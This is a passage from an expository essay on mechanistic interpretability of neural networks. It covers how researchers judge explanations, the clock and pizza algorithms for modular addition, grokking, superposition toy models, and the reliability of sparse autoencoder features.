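He illustrated the idea with heat in an imaginary building. Two rooms have thick walls, and a thin partition divides each room into two cubicles. The first room's cubicles are at 24 and 16 degrees, and the second room is at 30 throughout. The difference between a room's two cubicles halves every minute, while the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks by 1 per cent a minute. After five minutes the first room's cubicles differ by only a quarter of a degree, and the room's average temperature has risen by about the same amount. Over a few minutes, one can study the first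 room and ignore the second. Over several hours the second room matters, but only through its average temperature. If the walls were as thin as the partitions, one could neither ignore the second room over a few minutes nor treat it as a single average over several hours.

A trained network has no built-in boundaries between its parts, since any part may affect any later one through the residual stream. Whether the network is nearly decomposable also depends on how one divides it, because single neurons might interact strongly while certain directions in activation space hardly interact at all. The gradient-trained copy of the skull network is an example of one that is not nearly decomposable, since changing one weight smeared the whole image. The number of connections also matters, because a part with one strong connection and a thousand weak ones may depend more on the weak ones combined.

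Treating weakly connected parts as separate always introduces some error, and researchers have to decide how much to accept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

### What makes something a working part

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers of science Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to a final one. A mechanistic explanation shows how such entities and activities produce the thing being explained. For example, one can explain why a heated metal rod gets longer by citing the law that metals expand when heated, but the mechanistic explanation is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases their average spacing and so lengthens the rod.

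Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that a great virtue of such explanations is that they support intervention. Anyone who knows which components produce an effect has a good idea of how to change it.

In 2007 Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for whether a component belongs to a mechanism. Changing the component has to change the behaviour of the whole, and getting the whole to perform the behaviour has to change what the component does. If a brain region helps people remember words, damage to it should impair their memory, and the region should become more active when they memorise a list. Stopping the heart would also stop them remembering, but memorising a list barely affects the heartbeat, so the heart is a background condition and not part of the mechanism.

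Ablation, patching and steering provide the first half of Craver's test for a network. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, for example, Claude's rhyme changed. For the second half, they would give the network inputs that require the behaviour and record whether the component responds. A response is weak evidence on its own, because a new input changes almost every activation in the network. Researchers get stronger evidence by comparing inputs that differ only in whether they require the behaviour, such as the line about the carrot with and without a request for a rhyme.

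Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, count an activation as a representation only if it carries information that the network uses and can also be wrong. For example, if researchers take the activation that supposedly represents French from a run on a French text and patch it into a run on an English one, the network should become more likely to treat the English as French.

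Mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. In an account of memory, a neuron's firing may be a single step, but it has its own mechanism, in which channels in the cell's membrane open and close. Williams and colleagues therefore doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge each proposed set of parts by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and they expect the best choice to depend on what researchers want to do.

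### Whether there is an explanation to extract

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability more strictly than most researchers in the field do. Under their definition, an explanation qualifies only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network and not the larger product around it. If a chatbot answers a question about the weather by searching the web, part of the reason for its answer lies outside the network, and a model-level explanation does not cover that part. An ontic explanation refers only to things that really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a failure is the explanation that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This gives a chain of causes, but the aether does not exist. A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps.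 "The cube is heavy because it is made up of tungsten atoms" names real things but contains no steps. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

This research is worthwhile only if networks contain something to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Explanatory View Hypothesis* is that networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which people can extract and understand. A network that does well on new data has learned regularities in its training data, and the computation that uses them is the reason for its answers. They call the ideal description of that computation the *ur-explanation*. A researcher's explanation is good to the extent that it matches this ideal description.

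They defend this view with an old argument for scientific realism. Hilary Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Similarly, they argue, the success of neural networks on new data would be a miracle if their internal representations did not roughly correspond to things in the world. The longer version then applies the argument to the researchers' explanation of the network. If that explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm the representations it cites, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were not close to the ur-explanation.

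But a network may contain no explanation to extract. Block's machine would handle every new conversation perfectly without containing any theory of conversation, so success alone does not prove that a network contains one. A real network is too small to be a lookup table, but it could consist of hundreds of thousands of narrow rules, each good for a few kinds of sentence, that overlap enough to handle most new text. These rules would explain its success, and each might be real, causal and testable, but the network would have no general method for researchers to recover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may memorise some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics", and claim only that some models have learned genuine algorithms. This sensible concession means that researchers have to check the hypothesis for each behaviour rather than assume it.

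Their claim that the ur-explanation is unique is harder to defend. A theory's success may show that it is roughly right, but two descriptions at different levels of detail can both be roughly right, as Williams and colleagues would expect.

Even a well-organised network might use what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which no person could grasp. They therefore state a further conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good explanations, and its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form necessary for the field to succeed but offer no argument that it is true.

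### Tests for an explanation

Plausible explanations can conflict, so researchers need a way to choose between them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, cites two teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model on the same task. The most useful tests are whether an explanation is faithful, complete and brief, whether it predicts the network's behavior on new inputs, and whether it holds up when researchers intervene on the network.

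An explanation of a network can be faithful in a weak or a strong sense. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. For example, a description of decimal carrying is behaviourally faithful to a binary cash register. An explanation is *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it implies closely match the network's activations at each layer. The decimal description is not explanatorily faithful to the binary register, because the register's carries are different.

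An explanation is complete if nothing outside it contributes substantially to the behaviour. A full printout of the calculation behind one output is always complete. It is even a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input, but it is too long to meet the requirement of brevity.

The brevity of an explanation can be measured by the number of parts it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently, since a single part may itself be very complicated.

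Testing an explanation's predictions on new inputs helps show whether it fits only the examples its inventors had already seen, much as a held-out test set checks a trained model for overfitting. An explanation succeeds under intervention if it correctly predicts the effects of ablation, patching or steering.

A short explanation of a network's behaviour is often incomplete. Suppose a model favours "Paris" over "Rome" by 10 points, and the contributions of its attention heads add up. One head supplies 6 points, another supplies 2, and twenty more supply 0.1 each. The first head accounts for 60 per cent of the preference and the first two account for 80 per cent, but a complete explanation has to include all 22.

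*Evaluating Explanations* includes a formula that can settle such trade-offs, based on the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. It scores an explanation $E$ by

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. With complexity in bits and logarithms to base 2, an extra clause that costs 20 bits is worth adding only if it makes the data more than $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as probable.

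By this standard, an explanation of ordinary prompts might leave out the twenty small heads. But on an unusual prompt where the two large heads contributed nothing, the small ones could determine the answer, and an inspector relying on the two-head explanation would have no warning.

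## Small networks whose algorithm has been recovered

The explanation that comes closest to passing all these tests is of a very small transformer that adds numbers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around at 113 as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so 100 + 20 makes 7.

The network has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads two numbers and an equals sign, then gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got almost all of the others right, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers.

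### Addition by rotation

The network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. Its input weights turn a number $a$ into the point on a circle with coordinates $(\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a))$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ is the frequency. Counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle once at frequency 1 and 14 times at frequency 14. The network uses only a few frequencies.

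The attention heads and neurons then combine products of these values to find the point for the sum. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\psi$ the angle for $b$, the coordinates of that point are:

$$\cos(\theta+\psi)=\cos\theta\cos\psi-\sin\theta\sin\psi$$
$$\sin(\theta+\psi)=\cos\theta\sin\psi+\sin\theta\cos\psi$$

A full turn leads back to the same point, so totals above 113 wrap round automatically. Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer $c$ by adding up one cosine per frequency:

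$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. (The real network weights the frequencies slightly differently.)

A smaller case can be worked by hand. Take modulus 7, with $a=3$ and $b=5$, so that the right answer is 1. At frequency 1 each unit is a turn of about 51.4 degrees. The two numbers lie at 154.3 and 257.1 degrees, and their angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4, the position of 1. The scores are:

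| Candidate $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score as much as 0.62. Adding frequency 2 widens the gap because it puts different numbers next to each other, so wrong answers close to the right one on one circle are farther from it on the other. The right answer then scores 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.40.

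With modulus 113, the scores from a single frequency are much closer together. The right answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answers 0.998, a gap that a little noise could erase. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answer about 2.6.

### Evidence that the network works this way

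The researchers found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. The input weights could have contained waves at any of 56 frequencies, but only six were strong, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the scores form a 512-by-113 table. Waves at the five frequencies reproduce that table with an error of less than 0.55 per cent of its overall magnitude.

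Those waves pick out ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. If the network uses this algorithm, the activations along these directions should be the sines and cosines of the sum, and those functions account for between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation. Most neurons can also be understood individually, since for 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in the neuron's activation.

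Interventions supported the same conclusion. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70 per cent. When the researchers replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. When they instead deleted the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

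So the account is faithful in the stronger sense, since it matches the network's intermediate values as well as its outputs. But it described what goes into the neurons and what comes out without showing how the neurons turn one into the other.

### How the algorithm forms

Early in training, the network answered every training question correctly but still failed on questions it had not seen. Its accuracy on those questions rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

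Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for it in earlier versions of the network. They scored each version once with only the five frequencies left in its output, and once with only those five removed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training answers and did not use the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them increasingly, though its accuracy on unseen questions hardly changed. Accuracy on those questions jumped in the last stage, when the network lost what it had memorised. Training included a penalty on large weights, and the rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than a memorised list does. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never grokked.

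A later explanation, which Barez and colleagues credit to Varma and others, treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that is more efficient under the penalty. It correctly predicted a surprising effect called ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if it is trained further on too little data.

This is probably the best demonstration that knowing a network's mechanism can reveal something its behaviour does not show. However, it works only in retrospect, because the two measurements require the final frequencies, which nobody knows until training is over. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

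### Clocks and pizzas

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks could solve the same problem in another way. They called the algorithm above the clock. Their new one, the pizza, also starts with points on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b)=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

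Here $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ are the points for the two inputs. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, at half the angle of the sum or directly opposite. The neurons double the angle, which gives the same result in either case. This requires only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that replace negative numbers with zero.

The pizza's weakness is that the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the inputs are. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. The pizza's scores are therefore the clock's scores multiplied by $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$. In the modulus 7 example, this factor is 0.62 at frequency 1 and 0.22 at frequency 2. The right answer would still have the highest score, at 0.85, compared with 0.34 for the runner-up.

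Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. The fixed network's score for the right answer depended on the distance between the inputs, as the pizza algorithm predicts. When the researchers kept only one circle in its input weights, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. They also trained networks at many settings from fixed to ordinary attention. The learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention gained influence.

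In the same paper, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged their inputs in clean circles. With two, three or four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Most of the successful networks therefore fit neither of the neat descriptions.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, then worked out how the neurons in a pizza network double the angle. Each neuron responds to a slightly shifted version of the same wave, and its contribution to a score is like the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Added together, the rectangles approximate an integral:

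$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\phi$ is the shift. The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs.

The main network in the same study had fixed attention and so should have used the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in its scores and the pizza formula only 86 per cent. The clock formula fit better because most neurons had a weak second wave at twice the main frequency, which helps exactly when the inputs are opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues had seen similar extra circles and judged that they barely affected their own network's answers.

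Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock and the pizza are not two different algorithms. They downloaded the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and plotted the inputs to all neurons that share a frequency. Both networks produced the same flat disc, the shape expected of the pizza algorithm. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the clock as originally described does not arise in practice.

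This is strong evidence against two wholly separate mechanisms, but I would not say it rules out every difference. Zhong and colleagues had also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in each of the two inputs. The similarity was 99 per cent in their pizza network and 33 per cent in their clock network, and a shared disc doesn't by itself explain that gap.

### One template for all of them

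McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a more general description that covers both clocks and pizzas. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which concerns recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two sets share only one number below 91.

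Since 113 is prime, it has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. Each neuron is active only when the answer falls in its set, and only one answer fits the active sets across several frequencies.

The theory also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it uses $m$ random frequencies for addition modulo $n$. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer will beat every rival by more than $\delta m$, provided that

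$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

A network needs four frequencies at modulus 113, and eight at modulus 12,769, to have an even chance of a lead of 0.1 per frequency. The number of frequencies should therefore grow with the logarithm of the modulus. This prediction could easily have failed, but it held in the clocks, pizzas and simpler networks that McCracken and colleagues trained. However, one-layer networks without trainable input embeddings use every available frequency instead of a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

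### Shuffles and other groups

A similar dispute arose over harder versions of the task. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The ways of shuffling five cards form another group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order affects the result.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), argued that networks handle all groups as the clock handles addition. Matrices can represent the elements of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the two elements combined. Rotations of a circle are the simplest case. On this account, networks learn such matrices and multiply them. The account explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in the scores for addition modulo 113, but only 46 to 68 per cent for the symmetries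 of a 59-sided polygon.

Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks on shuffles under the same conditions. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), they gave a different account, in which neurons detect cosets. One coset is the set of all shuffles that move the first card to third place. If the first shuffle is in that coset and the second moves the third card to fifth place, the combined shuffle must move the first card to fifth, so the network can rule out every shuffle that doesn't. A few such facts are enough to identify the answer. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to unify the two accounts and argued that neither fully explained how the networks behave.

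These researchers were careful, had every weight, and studied networks with a few hundred neurons, yet they disagreed. They disagreed partly because they studied different networks, and changing the attention or the number of layers changes what training produces. Much of the rest of the disagreement was about the level of description. Clock and pizza are different ways of computing the same scores, and McCracken and colleagues describe a template that fits both.

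All sides in the modular addition dispute agree that the networks they analysed rely on waves at a few frequencies. They disagree about the steps that earlier accounts left vague. An explanation can account for 95 per cent of a network's scores and hold up under several kinds of intervention even if it misdescribes or omits one of the network's main steps. The same caution applies to similar percentages in studies of large models.

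### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

One way to judge an account of a network's algorithm is by whether it helps prove that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, called compact proofs. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes a great deal of computation. An explanation that is true of the network should allow a shorter proof.

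Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. There are about 17 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. But if one can show from the weights that a larger number always attracts more attention than a smaller one, and that the network copies whatever it attends to, then most of the checking consists of comparing pairs of numbers, of which there are only 4,096.

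A proof's length is the amount of computation needed to check it, and its tightness is how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the real accuracy. Shortening a proof tends to make it less tight, because a shorter proof leaves out more detail and must use the worst case for whatever it leaves out. A better explanation gives a tighter guarantee for the same length. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations also led to better guarantees for modular addition and other group operations.

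Yip and colleagues tried every input and found that their rectangles approximate the integral with an error of 3 to 5 per cent. Using only the weights, they could prove that the error was no more than 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency. Even this loose bound shows that they had some insight into the neurons, because they could not otherwise have proved it with so little computation. The gap between the bound and the measured error reflects what they had not understood. They explain that errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and that they had no efficient way to account for this.

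Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to the method in general. If twenty parts of a network each add an unexplained error of up to 0.1, a proof has to allow for a total error of 2, even though the total would typically be less than 0.5 if the errors were random and independent. The worst case grows with every extra layer. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases. People have also had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* calls the key bottleneck for larger models.

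### Knowing what to look for

All of these successes relied on mathematics that existed before the networks did. Modular addition is periodic, and sines and cosines are a natural way to describe anything periodic, so a Fourier transform was an obvious thing to try. It turned weights that looked like noise into a few clear peaks. For other mathematical groups, researchers could use the existing theory of matrices and cosets.

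Even with this help, researchers still learn which frequencies a network uses by inspecting it after training. Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks on addition modulo 113, changing only the random seed, and each network ended up with a different set of frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a partial explanation in which one frequency comes to dominate each neuron, and the frequencies' random starting values help determine which one.

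But as *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues, that analysis describes the weights in terms of waves from the start, so it assumes the structure whose origin it is meant to explain. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) also proves that a single neuron trained on this task need not settle on one frequency.

Researchers can follow the same general procedure with larger networks by proposing an algorithm, looking for its intermediate values, replacing parts of the network with formulas and checking whether it still works. But for a language model they have no equivalent of the Fourier transform, because no existing theory specifies which quantities a network should compute to summarise a contract.

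## Superposition and the extraction of features

The sparse autoencoder has been the main tool for finding a language model's features without knowing them in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list of candidates. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which people often confuse with the observation that many neurons are polysemantic.

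### Mixed neurons and crowded layers

Researchers have found individual neurons that are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated features. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The superposition hypothesis is that a layer stores more features than it has neurons. The features then can't all have their own neuron, which would explain why many neurons are polysemantic.

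Neurons can respond to more than one feature without superposition. For example, a network can multiply two numbers using the identity $xy=\tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right]$, with some neurons that respond to $x+y$ and others that respond to $x-y$. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ separately will find neurons that respond to both and may call them polysemantic. But the layer has only two features in two dimensions, so rotating the axes would separate them. Rotation can't separate features in superposition, because they outnumber the axes.

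Superposition can also occur in parts of a network that have no neurons, so it doesn't require polysemantic neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter a model. The network doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each of these numbers separately, so no single axis has a special status.

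"Superposition" also has an older, weaker meaning. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) quote Paul Smolensky's 1990 definition, under which a network uses superposition if it represents "A and B" as the sum of its representations of A and of B. They added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture containing both. This supports the assumption that features add up, but it doesn't show that there are more features than dimensions.

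### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to find out whether training ever produces superposition in the stronger sense. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ invented features. Each is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b)$$

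Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, and $b$ is a list of biases. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on the more important features.

Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping the $m$ most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it still does this if the features are often active, but if they are rarely active, it stores more than $m$. For example, it stores five equally important, rarely active features in two dimensions by spacing their directions 72 degrees apart, in a regular pentagon.

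Suppose the directions have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with value 1. Feature 1 then has a reading of 1, and its two neighbours on the pentagon each have a reading of $\cos 72°$, or 0.31, although neither is active. The other two features have readings of −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero. A bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' false readings but also lowers the true reading to 0.69. Lengthening the directions to about 1.2 and changing the bias to about −0.45 brings the true reading back to 1 and keeps the others at zero. The trained networks make a similar adjustment.

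With directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, the readings are:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring features can be active together without trouble. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, each pushes the other's reading below zero, and together they raise the reading of feature 2, which lies between them. The output therefore omits features 1 and 3 and wrongly includes feature 2.

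The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is active 5 per cent of the time, exactly one is active on about 20 per cent of inputs and two or more on only about 2 per cent. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81 per cent of inputs, and the network does better if it stores only two features and stores them properly. Most features of language are plausibly rare, since few sentences are about any one specific thing, such as a particular bridge.

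In toy models with more dimensions, features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and the network switched abruptly between arrangements as the features became rarer. Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes were probably partly a quirk of the toy model. The amount of superposition also depends on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the penalty on large weights was a good way to vary it. The toy models therefore show that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a language model contains.

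Superposition also makes connections harder to read. The table $W^{T}W$, read as a wiring diagram, shows a connection of strength 0.31 between neighbouring features, but this connection does nothing useful and exists only because the directions are crowded. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general, rather than on one prompt at a time.

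### Recovering the list

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, it should be possible to work backwards from many activations to the list. A sparse autoencoder attempts this in two steps. An encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes how strongly each feature on the list is present, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

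Here $z$ has one entry per feature and is usually many times longer than $h$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active features, scaled by $\alpha$. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every activation, and no single feature would need to mean anything. Some newer versions, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest features.

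In the pentagon, the network's two numbers are the same when features 1 and 3 are both active at full strength as when feature 2 is active alone at 0.62. Even an autoencoder with all five correct directions would represent the first case as feature 2 alone, because the penalty for that description is 0.62 rather than 2. The description with the smaller penalty is usually right when features are rare, but here it leaves out the two features that are active.

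*Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of sparse autoencoders, gives a general condition that removes the ambiguity. There is only one description with $k$ or fewer active features if, in every set of $2k$ directions from the list, none is a combination of the others. In a plane, one of any three directions is always a combination of the other two, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. Directions in a space of several thousand dimensions can meet the condition for much larger $k$.

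After training, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate each feature most. A language model reads these passages and writes a description of the feature, such as "percent symbols". Researchers then test how well the description identifies other passages that activate the feature. They can also strengthen or weaken the feature and observe how the model's output changes.

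The basic idea is much older than language models. Klindt and colleagues trace it through decades of work on the brain and on word meanings. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues rewrote lists of numbers representing words as sparse combinations. Precision on a test of how well people could understand the components rose from 46 to 92 per cent.

Anthropic made the method popular for transformers. In 2023, its researchers decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text and DNA sequences. In 2024, they applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using lists of up to 34 million features. One feature corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model responded that it was the bridge.

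These features were very readable, and the intervention showed that at least one of them affected behaviour. But Klindt and colleagues classify the main finding of both studies as *qualitative* interpretability, and readable features are easy to get.

### Readable features in a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. As a control, they also trained autoencoders on copies of the models with random weights, which had learned nothing. For each autoencoder, they had a language model describe 100 features, then scored how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated each feature.

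In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. Both did far better than a version that received fresh noise in place of each token, which scored near chance.

An autoencoder can find a feature for the word "Tuesday" even in a random network, because the word enters as the same list of numbers every time and random weights scramble that list without erasing it. A language model can then describe the feature accurately, even though the network does nothing useful with it.

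The same experiments also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features should. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models, and they note that Anthropic's 2023 study did find a clear difference in scores for its one-layer transformer. Their result discredits the average readability score as evidence that an autoencoder has found what the model learned, but it doesn't cast doubt on features whose effects have been confirmed by intervention.

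### Different seeds, different features

If a model has one true list of features, two autoencoders trained on it should learn the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched each feature with a counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the counterpart's.

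Paulo and Belrose compared the features found by autoencoders trained on the same model and data from different random seeds. With about 32,000 features on a small Pythia model, 42 per cent were shared, and with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model from Meta, 30 per cent were. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Many unshared features had good descriptions, so any single run misses readable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not an inventory of what the model "truly" uses.

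Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed reply. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, and most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. (The figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the model was different and the matching rule looked only at decoder directions.)

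The unstable features mattered much less. Removing them barely worsened the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Their descriptions were also more superficial. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

Taken together, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The autoencoders divided that region differently, just as one can describe positions in a field using either north–south and east–west axes or diagonal ones.

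This rescues a good part of the list, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that even when two lists are fairly similar, the encoders often assign different strengths to the features. It also argues that runs must agree with each other to find the true features. Agreement doesn't prove that the features are true, since all the runs might share a bias. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes some of the inconsistency to the encoder, which has to pick the right features in one quick step. Its method instead searches for the best few features for each activation separately, and the paper reports considerably more consistent lists.

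### Splitting, absorption and missing information

The person who trains a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it lists, and that number affects which features appear. A feature for legal text in a short list might become separate features for contracts, statutes and court citations in a longer one. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it means they cannot count a model's features by counting the entries in the list.

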